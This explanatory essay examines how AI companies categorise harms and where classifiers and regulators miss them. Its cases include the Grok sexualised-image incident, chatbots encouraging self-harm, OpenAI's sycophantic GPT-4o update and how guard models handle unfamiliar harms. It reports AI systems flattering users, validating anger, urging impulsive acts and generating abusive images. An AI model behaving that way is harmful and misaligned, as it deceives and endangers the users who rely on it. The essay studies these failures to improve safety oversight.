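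OpenAI has not obviously retreated to vaguer categories either. A year after the Raine suit, its published tests included separate results for emotional reliance and for self-harm among users under 18. By then it faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The tests are only modest evidence against the fourth step, because a company could publish detailed tests and still keep few flags on individual users.

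American law on child sexual abuse material offers a longer record. It requires a provider that learns of such material on its service to report it to a national clearing house, but imposes no general duty to search for it. Many large platforms search anyway and send millions of reports a year, although the fourth step implies that they should avoid looking. Public disgust, advertisers and the companies' own values evidently outweigh the legal incentive not to search. They may not outweigh it for a harm that is harder to recognise, such as a chatbot slowly encouraging despair.

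The incentive is therefore real but probably small, and it affects whether a company looks for harms more than how finely it labels the ones it finds. A company that wants to know less can delete flags after a week or never count them by user, and either would hide more from it than merging two categories would.

### Protecting companies that look

Lawmakers can try to remove the penalty for searching. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a hosting service isn't liable for a user's illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. On its own, that rule would give services a reason not to look. Under Article 7, therefore, a service that voluntarily searches for illegal content, diligently and in good faith, doesn't lose this protection solely because it searched.

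Article 7 would have been little use in either of OpenAI's cases, even if they had arisen in Europe. It protects a platform's search for illegal content, but a platform whose staff had found an illegal threat would still have to deal with it. It also covers only illegal content, and a boy's message that he wants to die isn't illegal. The exemption is for information that users provide, so it probably doesn't extend to what a chatbot writes.

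A protection for AI companies would have to draw a different line. A legislature could, for example, bar plaintiffs from using an unreviewed classifier score as proof that the company knew of a danger, but let them use anything that happened after an employee read the conversation. A company could then run a sensitive classifier with many categories without making each of its 100,000 false alarms a liability. But it would have a new reason to leave flags unread, so the protection would have to require the company to review them within a set time.

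### Penalising companies that don't look

The opposite approach is to hold a company liable for what it should have known. *Tarasoff* already works this way for therapists, who can't escape the duty by failing to notice what a competent colleague would have noticed. Under the same rule, a chatbot company couldn't use vague categories as a defence. If a careful company would have counted self-harm flags by user, a company that kept only an "unsafe" total would be judged as if it had counted them.

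Liability could lead companies to report too many people. If a company has to pay for every attack it fails to report, but nothing for reporting innocent people, its cheapest policy is to send the police all 100,900 names. The law professor Geist (2026) argues that making AI companies liable for failing to report private conversations creates its own risks. Users who expect to be reported to the police may also stop telling a chatbot, or anyone, that they are in trouble.

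A duty to review would avoid much of this, because a company could meet it without reporting anyone. The company would have to read the conversations behind its most serious flags, use written criteria to decide how to respond, and record its reasons. A court could then assess whether the decision was reasonable when the company made it, even if it turned out to be wrong.

Someone still has to write the criteria, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a single national minimum. After OpenAI's letter, he told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", Global News reported. A common threshold would at least stop a company from changing its own privately and announcing the change only after a shooting. The company would also not have to guess what a jury will later think it should have done about an account that mentions violence but no target,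 weapon or date.

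## Harms spread across several categories

A company that promises to review its most serious flags can still miss a dangerous conversation that doesn't score high enough for review in any single category. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and the chatbot encourages her. The self-harm team must read every conversation that scores at least 0.5 for self-harm, and the child safety team must read every one that scores at least 0.5 for danger to a minor. Because the girl writes in slang and only hints at her age, the conversation scores 0.4 on both, and neither team breaks a rule by leaving it unread.

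This is fragmentation, in which the owner of each category meets its standard but the harm still occurs. An auditor would pass both teams in this case, whereas in an ordinary failure an auditor can find a team that fell short.

Fragmentation is one form of the problem of many hands that Bovens described. The phrase comes from *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* by the political theorist Thompson (1980). Thompson rejected the common answers of blaming the person at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so willingly. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computer systems, where people can also blame the computer.

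Thompson's questions place responsibility in the girl's case on whoever set the two thresholds without assigning anyone the cases that fell just short of both, if that person could have foreseen the gap. They don't place it on either team, because neither knew that the other had left the conversation unread.

When a company assigns each category of harm to a team but doesn't decide who handles cases that fall into more than one, it becomes unclear who is responsible for those cases. Work can be divided without this happening. A hospital divides an operation between a surgeon, an anaesthetist and nurses, and can still say who is in charge of the patient. Similarly, an AI company could have a written rule that the child safety team handles every conversation with a possible minor and the self-harm team advises, so that an auditor knows whom to ask if a case goes wrong.

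### How separate thresholds miss a combined harm

Suppose a classifier gives a message a score of 0.4 in each of three harm categories, and the operator acts at 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, 40 percent of messages with that score really do belong in the category. The message probably doesn't belong in any particular one of the three. But if the three harms are independent, the chance that at least one is present is

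1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 ≈ 0.78.

The operator therefore ignores this message but acts on one that scores 0.5 in a single category and 0 in the others, even though that second message is less likely to be harmful.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all three scores depend on the same ambiguous phrase, the message may contain all three harms or none, and the chance that it contains any harm stays at 0.4. If the classifier detects harm but can't identify the category, that chance can be close to 1. An operator can find out which of these cases is closer to its own system by having reviewers read a sample of messages with several middling scores.

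Splitting a category can cause a system to miss a message it used to flag. A classifier that gave a message 0.8 for hate speech might, after the split, give it 0.4 for slurs and 0.4 for dehumanising comparisons, with neither score crossing a threshold.

Incident counts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company reviews any leaf category that reaches 10 incidents in a month. If five leaf categories under one parent have 8 incidents each, the company reviews none of them, even though the parent category has 40.

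Whether 40 is alarming depends on what is normal. Suppose each leaf averages 5 incidents a month, and incidents occur independently. The table shows how likely chance alone is to produce counts at least this high.

| What happened | Highest leaf count | Probability by chance | Parent count | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five leaves rose to 8 | 8 | 13% | 40 | 0.3% |
| One leaf rose to 15, the rest stayed at 5 | 15 | 0.02% | 35 | 3% |

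An increase spread over all five leaves is much easier to detect at the parent level, while an increase in only one leaf is much easier to detect in that leaf. Lowering the trigger to 8 wouldn't solve the problem, because at least one of the five leaves would reach 8 by chance in about half of all months.

The parent's total must also count each incident only once. If eight conversations each received all five labels, every leaf would show 8 incidents, and the parent should also show 8, not 40.

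### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X asked Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, to alter photos of real people, and it produced sexualised images of women and children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) puts the number that count as child sexual abuse material at 23,000 or more.

The incident involved at least four common harm categories: sexual content, privacy, harassment and the protection of minors. Suppose a user has the chatbot replace a woman's clothes with a bikini and posts the result as a reply to her. A sexual content team might see only swimwear, a privacy team might see a photo she had published herself, and a harassment team might find no insulting words. The harm comes from the combination, because the user made a sexualised picture of a real person without her consent and posted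 it where her friends would see it.

Three regulators opened cases. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) applies the UK's Online Safety Act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, is investigating both X and xAI, which provides Grok as a separate service. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the European Commission's case.

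| Regulator | Opened in 2026 | Main questions | Outside the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Did X assess the risk of illegal images, limit their spread and remove them quickly? | Images created by the standalone Grok |
| European Commission | 26 January | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being? | Grok as a separate service |
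| ICO | 3 February | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build safeguards against harmful altered images? | Harms that don't involve personal data |

The gap in Ofcom's case comes from how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act generally covers an image a chatbot creates only if users can share it with each other on the service, if the chatbot searched the internet to make it, or if it is pornographic. In the last case, the main duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the standalone Grok for creating illegal images. From 6 February, British law made it a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. That let the police pursue the user, but it didn't extend Ofcom's powers over chatbots.

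Child safety was divided too, between children as victims and children as viewers. Ofcom treats sexual images of children as illegal content, while separate duties cover children who see pornography. During the investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and in October Ofcom stopped investigating the duties on children as viewers without making any findings. Ofcom is still investigating the images of children, though someone who read only that it had dropped X's "children's safety duties" might think otherwise.

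X made a similar division in its risk reports. Vergnolle found that X interpreted "protection of minors" mostly as age checks and minors' access to the platform. Such an assessment would hardly cover a child who had never used X but whose photo someone altered there. In one report, X did cover child sexual abuse material, but called it a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate.

A simpler explanation than fragmentation is that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. If X had used one broad category for sexual harm but still left Grok out, it would have missed the danger just as easily. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission is also investigating whether X should have sent it a separate risk assessment before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on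 internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The incident is therefore better evidence of divided responsibility among regulators than among a company's teams. The Commission can examine several kinds of harm in one case, while the British investigations depend on whether an image was shared, who provided the chatbot and whose data it used. Ofcom hadn't reached even a provisional decision by its October update, and the Commission's case was still open in early December.

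An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that same week, giving this combination of harms its own category. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are better than enforcing the old ones. Her doubt seems fair for X, which the Digital Services Act already covered. The ban probably adds more for tools that aren't part of a large platform.

### What drug safety studies found

Drug regulators have worked on the problem of scattered harms for decades and have studied it with real data. They classify side effects with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which has five levels. For example, hepatitis B belongs under viral infections of the liver, which belong under liver and bile disorders. Analysts look for signals, which are patterns suggesting that a drug may cause a side effect. They usually count "preferred terms", narrow labels like "hepatitis B" at the second-lowest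 level.

Narrow terms can hide a safety signal by splitting up reports of the same harm. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If one doctor writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep", the two patients are probably recorded under different terms, and a table that counts each term separately understates how many people slept badly. Counting by parent category doesn't always help, because related symptoms can have different parents. MedDRA files lethargy under the nervous system, listlessness under psychiatric disorders and fatigue under general disorders, so a drug that makes people tired could cause a small increase in each of the three categories.

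The most direct comparison of narrow terms and groupings is by Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*. They used three algorithms to search the FDA's side-effect reports from 2001 to 2005 for signals involving 26 drugs. They ran each search on preferred terms, on the next level up, and on standard groupings of terms related to one medical condition. They then checked the signals against a database of documented side effects. They were most interested in signals for side effects that the drug's original US label didn't mention but that some published evidence supported, because these are the useful discoveries.

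The share of signals that were useful in this sense was lowest for preferred terms, higher for the next level up and highest for the standard groupings. All three algorithms gave the same order, so the result doesn't depend on one statistical method. But the test may have favoured the groupings, since a broad condition is more likely than a narrow one to have some published evidence behind it. Pearson and colleagues also note that a signal for a grouping is medically less specific, and that someone then has to examine the terms inside the grouping to find out what caused the signal.

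Other results favour narrow terms, or at least small groups. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* mentions separate tests in which grouping terms could find more signals but didn't necessarily find them earlier. The researchers suspected that their groups contained too many terms. For a safety team, finding a harm sooner may matter more than eventually finding more harms.

Large groups also include unrelated cases. An analyst counting abdominal pain with MedDRA's own hierarchy would need to combine at least two groups, one of which includes hiccups and bad breath. Proestel and colleagues warn that such unrelated terms could obscure a signal, just as ordinary months in the other four leaves obscured the jump to 15 in the table above. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* recommends short, targeted lists instead. One FDA list for anxiety has only five terms,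 including nervousness and panic attacks.

The FDA built 104 groupings for its own reviewers, most with a strict and a loose version. Proestel and colleagues tested them using 459 late-stage trials. For each grouping, they compared people who took drugs already known to cause the reaction it covered with the control groups. For 93 percent of the strict groupings and 94 percent of the loose ones, the reaction was more common among people taking the drugs.

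That is a low bar, because an increase of 1 percent would count as a success and a grouping that measured only chance would pass about half the time. The test also didn't compare the groupings with single terms, a comparison Proestel and colleagues list as possible future work. The test shows that the groupings broadly work, but not that they catch side effects that single terms would miss.

Analysts can combine grouping and splitting. In *Identifying adverse events of vaccines using a Bayesian method*, Crooks, Prieto-Merino and Evans (2012) kept the narrow events separate but shared information between related ones. This resembles moving each leaf's failure rate towards its parent's average, except that they used medical knowledge to decide which events were related.

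As in these studies, scattered cases of AI harm are probably easier to detect when grouped, but the best group size may be quite different. A drug trial has a control group, while a chatbot company can usually compare this month only with earlier months or an older model. The company could still repeat Pearson's comparison on its own records. It would take ten incidents it discovered late, replay the flags from the preceding months, and see whether the leaf categories, their parents or some other grouping would have raised an alarm first. It would also have to count the false alarms from each.

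### Remedies

A company can start by allowing several labels per item. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that separately scores 14 harm categories and a "benign" label. It assigns every label that reaches 0.5, or the highest-scoring label if none does. If a prompt scores 0.4 in three harm categories and 0.3 for benign, it gets a harm label and the model can treat it as unsafe. If benign scores 0.45, the prompt gets the benign label, and the category scores alone wouldn't stop it. The model therefore also separately judges whether the prompt as a whole is safe.

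If any harm label is enough to treat a prompt as unsafe, more harmless prompts will be wrongly flagged as the number of categories grows. If each of 14 categories wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, and the mistakes were independent, about 13 percent of harmless prompts would get at least one harm label. Applying several labels also doesn't settle who should act. Two teams can see each other's flags on the same conversation and both assume that the other is dealing with it.

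Thresholds on a parent category catch harms that are spread across its leaf categories. They work best alongside leaf thresholds, since each catches harms the other tends to miss. FDA reviewers are expected to do something similar, checking a grouping first and then its individual terms to see whether a few of them explain the difference.

A parent threshold wouldn't have helped much with the Grok images, because sexual content, privacy, harassment and child safety usually have different parents. The FDA's approach to tiredness seems more useful. A company could define a grouping called "sexualised images of real people" that draws on all four categories, and count each image in it once. Because the grouping is only a way of searching existing labels, the company could add or change it without interrupting any category's record over time, though somebody has to think of the grouping first.

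Reviewing whole conversations or accounts catches harms that no single message reveals. In the Raine case, the flags would allegedly have revealed such a harm if anyone had added them up. Adding up flags is hard because messages in one conversation are rarely independent. If 30 messages each had an independent 10 percent chance of showing a crisis, the chance that at least one did would be 96 percent, but that figure is unreliable when the messages are related. A person should therefore read the conversation before the company acts.

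Reading whole conversations also intrudes more on users than checking one message. A company could limit this by reviewing only conversations that come close to the threshold in two or more categories. With a rule like "two scores above 0.3", somebody would have read the 15-year-old's conversation.

The remaining remedy is to give each parent category one named owner, who answers for all its leaves and for the gaps between them. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports*, which deals with the European Medicines Agency's side-effect database, EudraVigilance, defined each safety concern broadly but ran the calculations on narrow terms, so an increase in any one term could point to the wider concern. An AI company could likewise set a separate alarm for each leaf and send them all to the parent category's owner.

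Cases that fall under two parent categories need another rule. The simplest is that the first owner to receive a case keeps it until another owner accepts it in writing. For the 15-year-old, one person would then be on record as having the case, even if the self-harm and child safety teams disagreed about whose it was.

The owner also needs enough staff and the authority to delay a launch. Otherwise the company has only chosen someone to blame, and by Thompson's criteria a person who couldn't have prevented the harm isn't responsible for it. In a safety team of two or three people, each would have owned several categories, and it would have mattered little who owned which.

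Regulators can pass cases to each other in the same way, but only within their legal powers. Ofcom says it works closely with the ICO, but it can't accept a case that falls outside its powers under the Online Safety Act. Parliament would have to decide which regulator is responsible for illegal images created by a standalone chatbot.

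## Harms that no category names

A company can give every category an owner and still have nobody responsible for a harm that isn't on its list. This can happen because nobody foresaw the harm, because people foresaw it but never built a test for it, or because the cases got a poor label when the list had no better one. This last case differs from misfiling, where a suitable category exists but the reviewer picks another.

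| Failure | How an outsider can recognise it | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen harm | No policy, paper or taxonomy mentioned it before the first cases | Reading incidents and complaints for things nobody expected |
| Untested harm | Documents mention it, but no test for it could have stopped a launch | A test that can delay a release |
| Ill-fitting category | Old records hold cases under a label that doesn't describe them | A "none of these" option, and someone who reads what ends up there |

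A company that missed a harm has a reason to call it unforeseen, since that makes the miss sound like bad luck. The dates on old documents can often show whether it was unforeseen.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started restoring the old version on 28 April.

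The update had passed OpenAI's checks, doing well on the standard test sets and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their reactions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy.

Experienced staff also talked to the model before launch, and some said it felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI went with the good numbers over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

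OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. One change rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. The A/B test was a poor check on that change because it also relied on what users liked.

Sycophancy was mainly an untested harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for a while. The related harm of emotional reliance had a longer history. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) listed over-reliance on human-like chatbots as an "anticipated risk" and gave the example of an anxious user who asks a chatbot for a therapist or a friend. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported that some early testers had seemed to be forming a connection with the model, and said it intended to study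 emotional reliance further. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) was out by the month of the update. But OpenAI hadn't made any of its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process.

The testers' complaint is also a small example of a category that fits poorly. A manager can overrule a worry about "tone and style" more easily than a worry about "sycophancy", although both may be about the same replies.

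Dividing the existing safety categories more finely wouldn't have helped. OpenAI could have split self-harm into 20 subcategories and still not covered a chatbot that praises a ruinous business plan.

### The tests OpenAI added

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. In August 2025, it reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than earlier models. On 27 October, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

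OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October. A score of 1 means no response broke the policy.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |

OpenAI ran the two new tests on the August version only after launching it. The share of bad responses fell from 49 to 2 percent for emotional reliance and from 73 to 7 percent for mental health. The test conversations were deliberately hard, as in OpenAI's other main content tests, so the starting scores overstate how often the August version gave bad responses in ordinary use.

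Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found smaller improvements, with 42 percent fewer undesired answers on emotional reliance and 39 percent fewer on mental health. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even experts differ somewhat on what counts as a good answer.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave the same figure for users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Attachment is usually far less dangerous, but it is evidently common enough to test for.

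The new categories also leave gaps. OpenAI left depression out of the mental health test because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute cases, so a user who becomes depressed over several months without mentioning suicide may fall outside both tests. Neither new test measures sycophancy in general, such as flattery about a user's business plan.

### What a classifier does with an unfamiliar harm

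Many classifiers are closed-set, which means they assign every item to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose a chatbot persuades a lonely user to stop seeing her friends, and a classifier must divide a probability of 1 among self-harm, fraud and hate speech. It might give self-harm 0.5, and the operator would then count the conversation as self-harm.

An open-set classifier can also label a message "none of these". The simplest kind does so whenever its highest probability falls below a threshold. But the highest probability is also low for a message that could be either fraud or hate speech, so the threshold can't separate new harms from ambiguous cases of known ones.

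Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) developed a more informative approach in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*. Their classifier has a separate catch-all for unknown kinds under each parent category. These catch-alls are meant to let it classify an unfamiliar animal in a photo as either a new kind of cat or a new kind of animal altogether.

There are no training examples of a category nobody has seen, so the researchers made some by hiding known categories. When they removed "Persian cat" from the list during training, photos of Persian cats became examples of "new cat", and when they removed all cats, the photos became examples of "new animal". The developer of a guard model could hide the category for suicide instructions, which sits under self-harm, and train the model to label those examples "new kind of self-harm".

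The researchers set their best classifier to name the exact category for half of the familiar photos. It then chose the right parent category for 54 percent of photos of new kinds in an animal data set, 43 percent in a bird data set, and only 19 percent in ImageNet, a much larger collection with about 16,000 new categories. Image recognition has improved since then, but the researchers could raise these percentages only by getting more of the familiar photos wrong. An operator would face the same trade-off, because a guard model that catches more new harms will probably also label more ordinary cases as new.

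### Reporting the parent when the leaf is uncertain

Sometimes a classifier can tell roughly what an item is but not which leaf it belongs to. Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), proposed that it should then report the parent. Their method weighs the chance that a label is right against how much the label tells the reader. If all leaves are equally likely beforehand, the information in a correct label *v* is

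*r*(*v*) = log₂(number of leaves in the taxonomy) − log₂(number of leaves under *v*).

Suppose a taxonomy has eight leaves, four of them under self-harm, and a message scores 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 on those four.

| Label reported | Chance it is right | Information if right | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best leaf | 0.30 | 3 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Self-harm | 0.90 | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |
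| Harmful | 1.00 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The best leaf and its parent, self-harm, tie on expected information, even though the leaf is probably wrong and the parent is very likely right. Deng and colleagues break such ties by adding a bonus λ for any correct label. The expected reward is then 0.9 + 0.3λ for the leaf, 0.9 + 0.9λ for self-harm and λ for "harmful". Any bonus above zero favours self-harm over the leaf, and only a bonus above 9 would make "harmful" the best answer. The operator chooses an accuracy target, such as 95 percent, and the algorithm searches for the bonus that just meets it.

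For public counts, it is more honest to report "self-harm, type uncertain" than a leaf that is probably wrong. A sudden rise in such labels could also mean a new kind of self-harm has appeared. But the method isn't designed to detect new harms, because it treats every item as belonging to one of the known leaves. When Lee and colleagues adapted it to unfamiliar photos, it did worse than their best method on all three data sets, scoring 11 percent against 19 percent on ImageNet.

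### Tests of guard models

Guard models are often good at recognising that an unfamiliar harm is unsafe. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small guard model twice, once on a full data set and once without any examples from four topics. These are its F1 scores for telling safe from unsafe prompts, as percentages.

| Topic | Trained with the topic | Trained without it |
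|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

A request for help with violence probably resembles other harmful requests in the training data, while a request for the full text of a novel looks harmless. Emotional reliance may be closer to copyright infringement than to violence, since an affectionate message to a chatbot also looks harmless.

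Other tests measure whether a guard model can apply a category from a description, without having seen it in training. *SafeVision* (2025) presents an image guard model and tests it on eight such categories, including gambling and cults. The model did about as well as general-purpose models, while two other specialised guard models did much worse. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which developers train a model on one policy and try it on others with different categories. These tests matter to an operator that wants to add a category quickly, but they only cover harms that somebody has already noticed and named.

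It's much harder for a model to notice that no category fits. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half the categories from each of seven test sets and asked models whether each unsafe item belonged to any that remained. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores between 15 and 43 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini between 32 and 57, because both tended to force items into the remaining categories. The researchers had trained their own model, ProGuard, on lists with categories missing at random, and its larger version scored between 57 and 68.

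Being better at sorting familiar harms didn't make a model better at noticing unfamiliar ones. On one of the test sets, Gemini chose the right category from the full list for 63 percent of items and ProGuard for 49 percent, but Gemini was far worse than ProGuard at noticing when the right category was missing. Newer general-purpose models may do better than these two.

Guard models that read a written policy can keep flagging content after the rules it broke are removed. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the rules each item broke and checking whether the model changed its verdict to "safe". A small general-purpose model changed its verdict in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when it reasoned step by step. DynaGuard, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36 percent.

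The researchers count a change to "safe" as the right answer, which makes sense because an operator who deletes a rule normally wants to allow what it banned. But a model that follows the policy this faithfully will also allow any harm the policy's author forgot, because it can't tell whether a rule is missing on purpose. An operator could add a final rule to flag anything else likely to cause serious harm, and have people read anything flagged under that rule.

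### Taxonomies revised from incidents

Incident records can reveal categories that a taxonomy lacks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the harm in each case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Ten of the tracker's 13 harm categories come from a taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

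All three of these harms were foreseen. But a list without psychological harm has no obvious place for a case in which a chatbot feeds someone's delusions, unless the case ends in an injury or some other listed harm. MIT rates stored reports, so it can apply a new category to old incidents and avoid a break in the record.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents by hand, starting from the combined categories of two earlier taxonomies. They ended up with 41 types of harm. Only one, which they called "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the literature they had reviewed. They found 26 cases of it, including some in which people sent magazines so many AI-generated stories that the editors stopped taking submissions online.

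One new harm out of 41 suggests that entirely unforeseen harms are rare, but the method probably makes them look rarer than they are. Researchers who start from an existing list tend to fit cases into it, and an incident database contains only harms that somebody recognised and reported.

Slow harms are the most likely to be missing from incident databases. The study found one case of over-reliance and one of addiction. OpenAI estimates that 150,000 of every 100 million users are attached, which is far more than two, although the estimate doesn't count incidents and many of those users may be fine. According to the study, the databases define an incident as a single event, while some harms build up over months.

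Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more gaps when they studied 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They largely kept the broad categories of earlier taxonomies, but a pilot round turned up cases that the narrower categories for adults couldn't describe properly. They added subcategories for these cases, including sexualisation, compulsive use and over-reliance. The missing subcategories had been easy to overlook because the earlier taxonomies already had suitable broad categories.

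Even the new leaves miss some harms, because each incident gets only one category for the harm to the individual. The researchers filed the case of a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot under loss of life, and recorded over-reliance in a separate field as part of the cause. A count of the harm categories alone would therefore leave this case out of the total for over-reliance.

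Some harms also need to be measured over more than one message. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) argues that it is hard to tell from a single message whether someone uses a chatbot compulsively, so a test that scores one reply at a time will mostly miss the problem. An operator that adds a category for over-reliance has to apply it to whole conversations, or perhaps to months of use.

### Whether long lists hide new harms

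A new harm can be even harder to notice in a coarse taxonomy than in a fine one, where critics fear it will be filed under the nearest of 300 categories. If a chatbot isolates a user from her friends, "psychological harm" is a correct label, so an auditor who rechecks it will find no mistake.

Suppose a new harm produces 30 cases in a month. The table shows how visible these cases would be if ordinary cases occur independently, which makes the standard deviation (the typical random variation) the square root of the usual count.

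| Where the 30 cases go | Usual count | Count this month | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad category | 1,000 | 1,030 | 0.9 |
| One leaf | 20 | 50 | 6.7 |
| Thirty leaves, one case each | 20 each | 21 each | 0.2 each |
| A small catch-all | 50 | 80 | 4.2 |
| A large catch-all | 2,000 | 2,030 | 0.7 |

The broad category hides the new harm completely. The long list reveals it if all 30 cases end up in the same leaf, even the wrong one, because someone who investigates the jump will see that the label doesn't fit. If the cases scatter, the critics are right, and adding up the 30 leaves would hardly help, since a rise from 600 cases to 630 is only 1.2 standard deviations.

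The ProGuard scores show that models force new harms into old categories, but not whether they put the same kind of harm in the same category each time. A single classifier probably labels similar messages fairly consistently. Human reviewers disagree more as categories get narrower, so they seem more likely to spread similar cases across several categories.

Fine categories can also prompt developers to cover harms before any user reports them, as the 2,940 subcategories in *HaloGuard 1.0* did. But this helps only in areas that somebody has thought to subdivide, so even a list that long can leave out a whole kind of harm.

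The objection seems stronger against lists that don't let reviewers answer "none of these" than against the length of a list. A short list without that option has the same fault, and the mistakes it causes are harder to find.

### When a catch-all gives early warning

An operator can use a catch-all category to notice new harms if it normally holds few cases. The one in the EU's moderation database works poorly for this because platforms have to use it for ordinary nudity and breaches of product-photo rules. Suppose a catch-all receives 10,000 cases a month, 50 of which involve a new harm. A reviewer who reads 300 at random has about a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 50, but only about a 44 percent chance of seeing two or more and perhaps noticing a pattern. If the operator first moves 9,000 routine cases into other categories, a reviewer who reads 300 of the remaining 1,000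 can expect to see 15 cases of the new harm.

Reviewers also need to record why they used the catch-all. Jiao and colleagues couldn't assign an individual harm category to 112 of their incidents because the reports lacked detail, not because the list lacked a category. An operator could let reviewers choose from three reasons, "not enough information", "fits several categories" and "fits none". A rise in the third would be the best sign of a new harm, especially if reviewers had to describe each case in a sentence.

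Somebody then has to act on the descriptions. An operator could decide in advance to create a provisional category whenever ten similar cases appear in a month, and to give it an owner and a first set of test prompts. The operator could then search older cases to see when the harm began. An AI developer could use the provisional categories to meet its duty under the EU's code of practice to look for risks beyond the four named ones.

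A catch-all category can collect only cases that have already been flagged. It would probably have collected few examples of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because a classifier for hate speech or self-harm would not flag a compliment. The warning came from testers who said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI could record such remarks in the catch-all category and require someone to investigate them and write down an explanation before launch.
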